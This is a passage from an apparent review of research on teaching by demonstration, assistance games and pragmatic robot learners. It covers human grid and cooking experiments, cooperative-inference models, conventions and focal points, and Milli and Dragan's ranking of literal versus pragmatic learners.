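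*Communication in Action* includes a second study in which teaching could mean giving up points. Ho and colleagues had 80 people cross a grid to a goal worth 50 points. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. From a green "jumper" tile, a move sometimes carried the player two squares instead of one, skipping the square in between. This happened three quarters of the time with strong jumpers and a quarter of the time with weak ones. All the jumpers in a round had the same strength.

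Everyone knew whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The 41 people in the Show group also knew that a partner would watch them and then say which the jumpers were. They knew they would win 50 points if the partner was right and lose 50 if the partner was wrong.

By watching repeated jumps from green tiles, a partner can see how often the jumps succeed. The partner can learn more from a jump over a red tile, because few people would try it with a weak jumper. Suppose a demonstrator takes such a jump 90 percent of the time if the jumpers are strong and 10 percent of the time if they are weak, and the partner initially considers both equally likely. After seeing the demonstrator choose the jump, the partner should think there is a 90 percent chance that the jumpers are strong.

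| Result of a jump over red | Belief in "strong" from the result alone | Belief in "strong" from the result and the decision to jump |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the red tile | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Lands on the red tile | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the partner considers the demonstrator's intentions, even a failed jump is evidence that the jumpers are strong. The partner would answer correctly 75 percent of the time after one safe jump with a strong jumper, and every time after one risky jump. The demonstrator loses an average of 2.5 points by taking the risk, a quarter of the 10-point penalty, but the improvement in the partner's answer is worth 25 points.

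People in the Show group made 0.71 more jumps per round than those in the Do group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high (p < 0.0001 for both). Ho and colleagues also simulated a demonstrator who taught a partner that looked only at the results of jumps. That demonstrator jumped more often but didn't take more risks, so the Show group's extra risks suggest that people expected their partner to think about their intentions.

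Of the group's experiments, this one comes closest to showing a real sacrifice, but the sacrifice is small. If each extra jump added one step, people lost about 0.7 points per round by making extra jumps, and the points at stake were several times what a risky jump could lose. The experiment shows that people will risk a small loss when teaching brings them a larger gain, which is what a partner in an assistance game should do. To find out how much they would give up, researchers would have to increase the points lost by jumping, or lower the value of the partner's answer, until people stopped teaching.

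The Do group's behaviour was not entirely greedy here. The bonus-teacher model fitted it better than the greedy model did (p < 0.0001), though the improvement was far smaller than for the Show group. Some people may have tried to be clear even without an audience, or the bonus-teacher model, being more flexible, may have fitted some other habit.

### What the observers learned

To test whether the demonstrations worked on people, Ho and colleagues showed them to new participants. In the tile study, observers judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous. The researchers told some observers, but not others, that the demonstrator was trying to communicate.

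A demonstration from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, which would raise an observer's accuracy from 80 percent to about 86 percent. Telling observers that the demonstrator was communicating multiplied the odds by 1.14, which would raise 80 percent to 82. Both effects were significant, and both factors also made observers more confident.

In the jumper study, 320 observers watched the demonstrations, four for each demonstrator. The Show group's demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach had no effect on accuracy (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that observers had less room for interpretation because they chose between two possibilities instead of eight.

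In both studies, learners gained more from the demonstrator's change in behaviour than from knowing about it. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), Ho and colleagues showed observers previously collected demonstrations and reported the same two benefits as in the tile study. This is not independent confirmation, because *Communication in Action* lists both that paper and *Showing versus Doing* as preliminary versions of the same work.

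### Teachers who simply play well

Human teachers did less well in another group of experiments. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) paired learners with teachers in a game where the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were good, triangles were worthless and squares were bad, and colour determined how good or bad an object was. The learner could see the shapes and colours, but only the teacher knew the values.

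After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent written messages and others replayed the level while the learner watched. Half of each group could see the shapes and colours as well as the values. For comparison, other people played alone and saw either the values or only the shapes and colours.

| Condition | Mean final score |
|---|---|
| Alone, sees the values | 168 |
| Demonstrations, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
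| Demonstrations, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| Messages, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
| Messages, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| Alone, sees only shapes and colours | 59 |

Teachers who wrote messages were almost no help when they could not see the shapes and colours. They could not write "pink circles are best", so they wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which did not help on the next level. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see what the learner saw. They closed about 40 percent of the gap between untaught players and those who knew the values.

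Both players knew that the teacher's score would not count, so a teacher could have picked up a bad object, or only a single object, to show its value without losing anything. Most teachers still played for the highest score. Their totals did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone and saw the values (p = 0.35), and the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where teachers scored less than the maximum.

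Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, repeated the comparison with rules of varying complexity. Each object was now worth 1 or −1, depending on its colour, its shape and whether it was solid or hollow. In an experiment with 208 pairs, written messages conveyed the rules better than demonstrations, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, a learner who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

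In a second experiment with 284 pairs, 75 percent of demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) earned the highest possible score. On one of the levels, teachers overwhelmingly went to a corner where all five objects were good, then moved towards the next best corner. A pedagogical demonstrator might have gone to a mixed corner instead and collected only the good objects, which would have scored less but shown the learner both what to collect and what to avoid.

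Teachers who could not see colours or shapes could not plan such a lesson, because they didn't know what the learner needed to tell apart. If the other teachers had been planning lessons, they should have played for the maximum score less often than these teachers did, but the rate of top-scoring demonstrations did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.21). Teachers found demonstrating easy, while learners found the harder rules difficult to infer from the demonstrations.

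A teacher who gets a top score may still have considered the learner, since several routes may be equally good and some may be clearer than others. But that teacher did not sacrifice any points, and in the 2020 experiment teachers could have done so without penalty.

Several differences between the tasks could explain why people taught so actively with coloured tiles and so little in the collecting game. The tile players could take as many steps as they liked, while the collectors had eight seconds. An efficient path across the tile grid may touch no coloured tiles, but a greedy collector still shows the learner several good objects. The collecting game also presented a new layout each round, so ten greedy demonstrations could teach more than one, much as optimal demonstrations from well-chosen starting squares do. Teachers in the collecting game may therefore have had less reason to depart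 from the best path, or they may not have thought of it. The experiments on choosing starting squares offer some support for the second explanation, since most people missed the most informative squares even when asked to be informative.

### Children as learners and teachers

Children can recognise a demonstration as a lesson from an early age. *Communication in Action* reviews several experiments in which adults performed the same action with or without addressing a child. In one, by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), infants watched an adult switch on a light with her head while her hands were either free or holding a blanket around her. When she had called the infant's name and made eye contact, infants copied the odd head movement more often if her hands had been free, as if she must have had a reason for not using them. When she had not addressed the infant, whether her hands were free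 made no detectable difference.

In an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), children watched a magnetic block pick up paperclips. An adult either dropped the block onto the clips by accident, placed it there deliberately without comment, or placed it there after saying "Look, watch this." The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to make them work if the adult had addressed them, and their effort showed no detectable difference between the accidental action and the deliberate but unannounced one. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. Ho and colleagues reproduced the main findings with a model of an observer who expects to be taught, but they built the model after the results were known, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

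Children also consider the learner when they teach. *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach* describes an experiment in which children chose which of two toys to teach someone about. The researchers varied how rewarding each toy was and how hard it was to figure out. The children's choices fitted a model that maximises the learner's reward minus the learner's effort. Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon later published the work in full. Stanford News (2019) reported that children aged five to seven chose to teach things that were both rewarding and difficult for the learner to discover alone.

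These children acted more like the partner in an assistance game than like a pure teacher, who would try to make the learner certain of everything. If a learner will soon discover how a toy works without help, a lesson about it adds little to the learner's later reward. But the children weighed only the learner's effort, so the experiment does not show whether a child would choose the more useful lesson if it were also more tiring to give.

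To judge the value of a lesson, a teacher needs some idea of what the learner already believes, and younger children have trouble with this. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes studies that asked children whether a friend had learned a game. Three-year-olds tended to say yes because they had taught it. Four- and five-year-olds looked at how well the friend played and could work out from mistakes what the friend had not understood. In the models' terms, a three-year-old assumes that any demonstration changes the learner's belief as intended, and so has no reason to choose a clearer one.

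### Teaching while hunting

Outside the laboratory, teaching takes time that people could spend on other things. Lew-Levy, Bombjaková and colleagues (2022), in *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill*, studied how BaYaka foragers in the Republic of the Congo taught adolescents to hunt with spears. The researchers fitted 17 adult teachers and 19 pupils with cameras and recorded 1,773 acts of teaching in 68 hours of footage. Teachers gave instructions, demonstrated throws, told stories about past hunts, and sometimes acted the part of the animal.

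The researchers estimated that 78 percent of this teaching was burdensome for the teacher. Instruction made up 52 percent of the acts and demonstration another 13 percent. However, the researchers judged the burden by category. They counted instruction, demonstration and giving the pupil a chance to practise as burdensome, because these interrupt the teacher's own activity or demand extra attention, and counted feedback and pointing things out as little burden. They did not measure how much meat a teacher lost by bringing a pupil along.

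The hunts could not show whether skilled hunters will accept a smaller catch in order to teach, because no group caught any prey and there were no hunts without pupils for comparison. The researchers had also asked the adults to teach, and gave every participant a machete at the end of the study. The footage does show that skilled hunters will put a lot of effort into teaching when asked.

The teachers adapted their lessons only roughly. Older pupils received less teaching and led the hunt more often, but the number of animals a pupil had already speared made no clear difference. Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that teachers used age instead because it was easier to judge. A demonstrator in an assistance game, by contrast, knows exactly what the learner believes.

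People can also refuse to teach. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes deep-sea fishermen in Hawaii before European contact who told only close relatives where the best fishing grounds were. Lobster fishermen in Maine were similarly secretive. A learner who finds the fishing ground may become a competitor. The two then no longer share a reward, so the argument that a teacher should give up some reward to teach no longer applies.

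Evolutionary models support the same point by weighting the learner's success. *Exploring new technologies for the future generation* describes a model by Ventura and Akcay in which a teacher maximises its own fitness plus the learner's fitness, with the learner's fitness weighted by their relatedness. Active teaching evolves only if they are related closely enough. In the eleven-cell corridor, ten deployments were enough to justify the detour for a demonstrator that valued the learner's reward as much as its own. A parent who gave a child's reward a weight of one half, their usual relatedness, would need 19 deployments, and someone who gave a cousin's reward a weight of one eighth would need 76.

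### People teaching a robot

People might behave differently when the learner is a machine. Malik and colleagues tested this in what they call a very preliminary pilot study. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked virtual meals with two simulated robots. The robot did not know which recipe the person had to make. Each player had two turns and could prepare only one ingredient per turn, so the person could not finish the meal alone.

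The researchers introduced one robot as a "student" that expected to be taught, and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching the person do the task as well as possible. The student followed a policy obtained by solving the assistance game, while the observer used ordinary IRL. Each participant played four games with each robot, one each with two, three, four and five possible recipes.

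Overall, teams with the student robot were only slightly more successful, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The student did clearly better with five recipes, but that result is based on twelve games with each robot. With two, three or four recipes, there was no clear difference. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student, and nine found it easier to work with, although the labels may have influenced their answers.

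Many participants said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots. One said that with either robot, she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If that is typical, people may teach a robot even after hearing that it doesn't assume they are teaching. But the researchers measured only the teams' success and the participants' opinions. They did not compare the participants' moves with those of people cooking without a learner, so the evidence that these twelve people were teaching is mostly their own account.

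## Learners that expect to be taught

The "student" robot in the pilot study by Malik and colleagues is a *pragmatic learner*, which assumes that the demonstrator chose its actions partly for what the learner would infer from them. The term comes from the study of language. Someone who hears "I ate some of the biscuits" usually concludes that a few are left, because a speaker who had eaten them all would have said so. A pragmatic learner reasons the same way about actions. If the demonstrator passed up an action that would have clearly signalled one goal, the demonstrator probably has a different goal.

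This leads back to the circle in Bayesian teaching, where the teacher's choices and the learner's interpretation depend on each other.

### Reasoning in a circle

Suppose a teacher wants to convey one of two concepts and can show one of two examples. Example 1 fits both concepts, while example 2 fits only concept 2. A literal learner that sees example 1 considers both concepts equally likely. But a teacher of concept 2 would do better to show example 2, so example 1 suggests concept 1.

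*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) solves such problems by starting from a literal interpretation, then alternately revising the teacher's choices and the learner's beliefs. In the table, the teacher shows each example with a probability proportional to how strongly the learner would then believe in the right concept.

| Round | Belief in concept 1 after example 1 | Chance that a teacher of concept 2 replies with example 1 |
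|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/9 |

The belief reaches 0.99 after 49 rounds and approaches certainty with more rounds. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) uses a two-concept example of this kind to show that a cooperative pair can communicate perfectly. In the limit, the pair is at a *fixed point*, where the teacher's choices suit the learner's interpretation and the interpretation is correct for those choices.

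That is a pure teacher. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, applied the same idea to a partner in an assistance game. Let b be the learner's belief, and let Q(s, b, a_D, a_L; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if the demonstrator takes action a_D and the learner takes action a_L in state s. The demonstrator sees the learner's action first and is noisily rational:

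P(a_D | s, b, a_L, θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b, a_D, a_L; θ)).

Here β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action, and the learner knows its value. The learner then revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_D | s, b, a_L, θ)·b(θ).

Finally, Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward from the next step on:

Q(s, b, a_D, a_L; θ) = r(s, a_D, a_L; θ) + γ·E[Q(s′, b′, a_D′, a_L′; θ)].

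Primes mark the next step. The learner doesn't know θ, so it chooses the action a_L′ with the highest average Q under its new belief b′.

A literal learner also applies Bayes' rule to a noisily rational demonstrator, but it assumes Q is the value of acting without regard to the learner's belief. For a pragmatic learner, Q depends on the new belief b′, because that belief determines what the learner does next. The demonstrator's choices depend on Q, and b′ depends on those choices, so the three equations must be solved together. Fisac and colleagues start at the last step, where Q is the immediate reward because no future reward remains, and work backwards. At each earlier step, they look for choice probabilities and beliefs that are consistent with each other, using the results from later steps.

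The equations also require the demonstrator to know the learner's belief. A person can't observe what a robot believes, so Fisac and colleagues assume she can work it out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise.

### Four recipes

Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. A person and a robot can both chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The pair earns a reward only for cooking the recipe the person has in mind, which she can't tell the robot directly.

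In one scenario, she wants tomato soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot assumes she acts as though it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot sees the same moves but reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

The researchers then computed how often the pair would succeed with four possible recipes, if the robot initially considered them equally likely.

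| Simulated person | Greedy person, literal robot | Teaching person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the person makes so many mistakes that neither pair does much better than a random guess among four recipes. At β = 5 the pragmatic pair succeeds more than twice as often as the literal pair. In this kitchen, the pragmatic pair, whose person teaches but still makes some mistakes, also succeeds more often than a literal pair whose person cooks perfectly without teaching.

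The comparison changes both players at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the person's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. It also gives the pragmatic robot an exact model of the person, including her error rate, which no robot would have in a real kitchen.

### A faster way to solve the game

The method used by Fisac and colleagues handles only small games and doesn't guarantee the optimal joint policy. The older method, which uses an imaginary coordinator, does guarantee it, but the number of rules the coordinator has to consider grows quickly with the number of recipes. Each rule specifies what the person does for every recipe she might want. In a kitchen with two ingredients, she can add either one or wait, so six recipes give 3⁶, or 729, rules. Combining these with the robot's three actions gives 2,187 options at each step.

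Malik and colleagues cut this to three. They noticed that a complete plan for the learner specifies how it will respond to each of the demonstrator's possible actions. Once that plan is fixed, the demonstrator, who knows θ, faces a decision with no hidden information. The algorithm can therefore calculate the demonstrator's best action for each θ instead of trying every rule.

It does so inside the *Bellman update*, the step in which a planner works out the value of a plan from the values of its possible continuations. If the plan σ starts with the learner's action a_L and continues with σ[a_D] after the demonstrator's action a_D, the update is

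V(σ, s, θ) = r(s, θ) + γ · max_{a_D} Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a_D, a_L) · V(σ[a_D], s′, θ).

The method avoids the circular dependence because this formula doesn't include the learner's belief. The demonstrator needs to know only which continuation each action will trigger, not what the learner will think. The algorithm uses the belief at the end, when it picks the plan with the highest average value. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still an optimal joint policy. To model a person who makes mistakes, they replace the maximum with an average over the actions she might take.

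They timed both methods on games with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Standard update | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The same idea also improved approximate planners. One found no successful plan for a five-ingredient game in an hour, but with the new update it solved games with up to seven ingredients.

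These are still small problems. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the assistance games studied before theirs had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer.

### Waiting as a signal

The faster method let Malik and colleagues examine what an optimal demonstrator does. In their clearest example, a person wants either a sandwich (one portion of meat and two of bread) or soup (one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes). The robot prepares meat first, which both recipes need.

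A greedy person picks at random from the ingredients of her recipe. Soup has three ingredients and a sandwich has two, and both include bread. If a literal robot starts with even odds and sees her prepare bread, it will put the chance of a sandwich at 60 percent. Someone who wants soup will therefore often lead the robot to favour the wrong meal.

In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. Preparing bread would be ambiguous, since either meal could start with it. In the researchers' games with three ingredients, the optimal pair always cooked the right recipe, while a greedy person with a literal robot failed up to half the time.

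The person doesn't give up any reward by waiting, at least if each player has two turns, as in the pilot study. Soup takes all four of the pair's moves, but a sandwich takes only three, so she has a turn to spare. Waiting also isn't the only signal that would work. If both players expected someone who wanted soup to prepare tomatoes, preparing bread would signal a sandwich just as well. The example shows that a planner can discover a signal that no greedy demonstrator would send, but it doesn't show that an optimal demonstrator has to use that signal.

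### The cap on a literal learner's belief

In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a pragmatic interpretation can help when even the best signal fails with a literal learner. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 and each incorrect placement loses 1.

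As calculated earlier, a block at the side raises a literal robot's belief in the low shape from b to 2b/(1 + b), and no other action can raise it more. The robot adds its own block at the side only if the raised belief exceeds one half, which requires b to exceed one third. Suppose b is 0.2 and the person wants the low shape.

| Person's block | Robot's belief in the low shape | Robot's block | Result |
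|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.33 | Top | Tall shape |
| Top | 0 | Side | Tall shape |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the cap with their single round of mutual reasoning, which produces a pragmatic robot that expects the person to act as she would with a literal robot. The literal robot chooses its reply noisily, so it sometimes makes mistakes. When its rationality parameter is 1 and b is 0.2, the person can expect these rewards.

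| Person wants | Expected reward from side | Expected reward from top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the low shape still prefers the side. But someone who wants the tall shape now prefers the top, because a block there makes the literal robot certain of her goal, while a block at the side leaves it with a one-third probability that she wants the low shape. A pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side therefore infers that the person wants the low shape, since otherwise she would have used the top. It places its own block at the side, and the pair earns the full 2. This works for every b between 0 and 1, so the person can correct the robot however wrong its initial belief is.

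This case has the same structure as the two-concept example, with the side as the ambiguous example and the top as the clear one. There, each round moved the belief only part of the way because the teacher sometimes chose the worse example. Here, one round is enough because the pragmatic robot assumes that the person always takes the better action, however small its advantage.

At b = 0.2, the person's choice is informative only because the literal robot is assumed to make occasional mistakes. If it never did, she would get the same reward from either placement, whichever shape she wanted. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below one third, the advantage of the clearer action shrinks exponentially as the literal robot becomes more reliable, so the person has to be increasingly precise to act on it.

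The problem shows up in a calculation with their formulas, where the pragmatic robot expects a noisily rational person with β = 5. If the literal robot in its model has a rationality parameter of 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape from 0.2 to 0.71, well above the literal cap of 0.33. If that parameter is 10, the belief rises only to 0.202. The method therefore works best when the pragmatic robot assumes the person is dealing with a rather unreliable literal robot.

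### Signals that cost nothing

One round is enough for an optimal joint policy when each goal leads the person to a distinct action and she loses no reward by taking it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such games *action-separable*. The result follows because no pair of policies can earn more than a pair in which both players know the goal. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

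The block game meets both conditions, since the pair earns the full 2 for either shape. The office-supplies game meets neither, because it has infinitely many values of θ but only three batches to signal with, and near θ = 0.5 the informative batch is worth slightly less than the greedy one.

Any game with more goals than actions also falls outside the class, since at least one action must be best for several goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this *split leverage* and leave it for later work. It is normal in larger tasks. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, placing one block can't show which of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures is the goal, so a builder has to reveal the goal gradually.

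The class therefore excludes every case in which a demonstrator has to give up reward to teach. It covers cases in which a greedy demonstrator has several equally good actions and a literal learner doesn't know why the demonstrator chose one over another.

### Do people reason this way?

*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar model on people. In its game, a designer knows which key opens which door in a small maze, and places identical-looking keys on trays to help a user get through. The hidden fact is how the keys work rather than what the user wants, but the reasoning has the same steps. A literal user assumes that a key opens whichever door is convenient from its tray. A pragmatic designer chooses trays with this user in mind, balancing clarity against the length of the walk. A pragmatic user then infers which key opens which door from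 that designer's choices.

Sixty people acted as designers and 50 as users, in 30 scenarios. In one scenario, users found a key in the middle, equally far from two doors. The literal model gives each door an even chance, but users favoured door 2, presumably because a designer with a key to door 1 would have used one of the trays on the left.

The pragmatic designer model correlated with people's placements at 0.95, compared with 0.32 for a model of a designer who cares only about the length of the walk. For users' judgements, the correlation was 0.95 for the pragmatic model and 0.91 for the literal one. This is strong evidence that people design for an interpreter, but weaker evidence that they interpret pragmatically, because distance alone predicted most of the users' judgements. Ying and colleagues also fitted each model's parameters to the data it was meant to explain, and they didn't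 test whether more rounds of reasoning would improve the fit.

### Choosing between conventions

There can be more than one fixed point, just as either of two codes would have worked in the lava example. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. The natural code is blue for blue and red for red, but the opposite code is also a fixed point. If she expects the blue button to get her the red object, she should press blue when she wants red, and the robot is then right to bring the red object.

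Fisac and colleagues suggest that people would solve this with *focal points*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that stand out to everyone. A slight initial association can be enough. Suppose the robot begins with a 55 percent belief that the blue button means the blue object, and the same belief that the red button means the red object. The person presses each button with a probability proportional to the square of the robot's resulting belief in the intended object. Successive rounds of mutual reasoning raise the robot's belief to 60, 69, 83 and 96 percent. An initial belief of 45 percent would lead to the opposite code, and one of exactly 50 percent would never change.

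Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the greedy person's behaviour as the focal point, because both players can work out what she would do and reason from there. In the block game, the reward would determine the code even without this reasoning, since a builder who used the top to signal the low shape would have misplaced a block. The sandwich game is a better test because bread and waiting are equally good signals. A greedy person who wants a sandwich would never wait while there was still bread to prepare, so reasoning from her behaviour favours bread. Yet the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues found uses waiting, so two sound methods can lead to different codes for the same game.

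One remedy is to start all agents from the same policy. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train an agent on the assumption that all past actions came from a fixed base policy. If that policy is random, the agent learns to draw no conclusions from its partner's choices. This agent then becomes the base for the next one, and repeating the process produces a series of agents that rely more and more on each other's choices. Each level of training has a unique solution, so agents trained separately should arrive at the same conventions.

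Some human conventions fall outside that ladder. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. They compared how often plays failed with how often they should fail if hints carried only their literal meaning. Plays failed less often than this prediction by 1.6 percentage points at the lowest level of the ladder, 21.7 at the fifth, and 26.2 among human players. Most of the human players' advantage came from using a hint about one card to tell a partner to play another, a technique that no level of the ladder learned. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the result describes trained players, not people in general. But it shows that a learner can't derive every human convention by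 reasoning upwards from literal behaviour.

A shared starting point also doesn't help when no option stands out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Training that prevents arbitrary habits, such as always choosing green, leaves the agents with no reason to prefer any card. The researchers let each agent see what its partner was attending to, much as people follow each other's gaze. With this information, agents that had been trained separately coordinated better in this game and two others than agents trained with the comparison methods.

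Focal points work only if the same things stand out to both players, and what stands out to language models doesn't always stand out to people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from two earlier experiments in which people tried to choose the same answer as a stranger. On one set of questions, the models coordinated with each other about as well as people did. They did clearly worse on the other set, where they favoured central options while people also used other cues. Longer reasoning didn't help, but when asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or outperformed people on both sets.

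Models that coordinate well with each other may still coordinate poorly with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) asked pairs to describe abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. In the last ten rounds, pairs of people chose the right figure 93 percent of the time, pairs of GPT-5 models 99 percent, and mixed pairs only about 70 percent. People used short analogies such as "the ice skater", while the models gave long geometric descriptions. When the researchers told the model to use brief analogies too, mixed pairs improved but remained less accurate than pairs of people.

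If the players can't agree on a code in advance, they may be able to learn one by trial and error. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analysed, the learner sees the reward after each round, so even without knowing θ it can discover which replies work. The shortfall over T rounds, measured against about 63 percent of the best pair's reward, grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players start with a shared code for announcing changes of policy, it grows only as the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall would be 1,000 rounds' worth of reward without the shared code and 100 with it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't know whether players without a shared code could learn as fast as those with one.

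## When the learner misjudges whether it is being taught

A pragmatic learner does well when it correctly assumes that the demonstrator is teaching. Milli and Dragan asked what happens when that assumption is wrong, using the example of a demonstrator who can walk on pavement or grass. The learner knows that walking on pavement is fine but doesn't know about grass. If grass is fine too, a greedy demonstrator is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogical demonstrator always walks on the grass to show that it is fine. If grass is off limits, both demonstrators keep to the pavement.

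Suppose the learner initially thinks grass is equally likely to be fine or off limits, then sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal learner expects a greedy demonstrator to do this half the time if grass is fine and every time if it isn't, so its belief that grass is off limits rises to two thirds. A pragmatic learner becomes certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were fine. This certainty is unjustified if the demonstrator was greedy, but the literal learner is less certain than it should be if the demonstrator was teaching.

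We can measure the effect of these mistakes by having the learner make its own trip. Crossing the grass earns 3 if grass is fine and loses 1 if it isn't. Walking round earns 0. Looking for a sign first loses 0.5 but shows whether grass is fine. After a demonstration on the pavement, the literal learner looks for the sign and the pragmatic learner walks round. After a demonstration on the grass, both cross.

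| Demonstrator | Learner | Reward if grass is fine | Reward if off limits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 3 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Greedy | Literal | 2.75 | −0.5 | 1.125 |
| Greedy | Pragmatic | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

### Three inequalities

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where both players receive the same payoff, whether reward or accuracy. Write U(D, L) for the expected payoff of demonstrator D with learner L. Let D₀ be the greedy demonstrator, L₀ the literal learner, D₁ the pedagogical demonstrator and L₁ the pragmatic learner. Then

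U(D₁, L₁) ≥ U(D₁, L₀) ≥ U(D₀, L₀) ≥ U(D₀, L₁).

Each inequality needs one premise:

1. The pragmatic learner is a best response to the pedagogical demonstrator, so replacing it with the literal learner can't raise the payoff.
2. The pedagogical demonstrator does at least as well with the literal learner as the greedy demonstrator does. It needn't be a best response, so a teacher may make mistakes as long as teaching does no harm overall.
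3. The literal learner is a best response to the greedy demonstrator, so replacing it with the pragmatic learner can't raise the payoff.

The second and third inequalities together imply that a literal learner with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a greedy demonstrator. Milli and Dragan take this as a reason to prefer literal learners when the designer doesn't know how people will behave.

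That advice goes somewhat beyond the proof, because the two mismatched pairs have different demonstrators and a designer can choose only the learner. The ranking shows that the literal learner has the better worst case, since both learners do worst with a greedy demonstrator and the literal learner does at least as well there. Which learner does better on average depends on how many people teach. In the example, the pragmatic learner scores 0.25 more than the literal learner with a teacher and 0.375 less with a greedy demonstrator, so it does better on average if more than 60 percent of people teach. If there were no sign to look for, the literal learner would risk crossing the grass after seeing someone on the pavement, and the pragmatic learner would do better on average if more than a third of people taught.

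*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives similar advice about a different mistake, in which the learner is wrong about what options the person had. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid error may be able to choose a less harmful kind.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the human demonstrations with safe and dangerous tiles from *Showing versus Doing*. They modeled the teacher as the bonus teacher, with the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's demonstrations best. Each learner selected the most probable of the eight reward functions, and they measured how often its selection was correct.

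As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic learner was significantly less accurate with the Do group than the literal learner was with the Show group. But the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one with the Show group, who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic learner's advantage in simulations therefore did not appear with real people.

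This result conflicts with the first inequality. The pragmatic learner was a best response to the simulated teacher, but the people in the Show group behaved differently from that teacher.

One possible explanation is that some people in the Show group weren't teaching. When Milli and Dragan fitted both models to each person, the greedy model fit better for 89.7 percent of the Do group, but the pedagogical model fit better for only 70.0 percent of the Show group. They then simulated a group in which 70 percent of people taught and the rest were greedy. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

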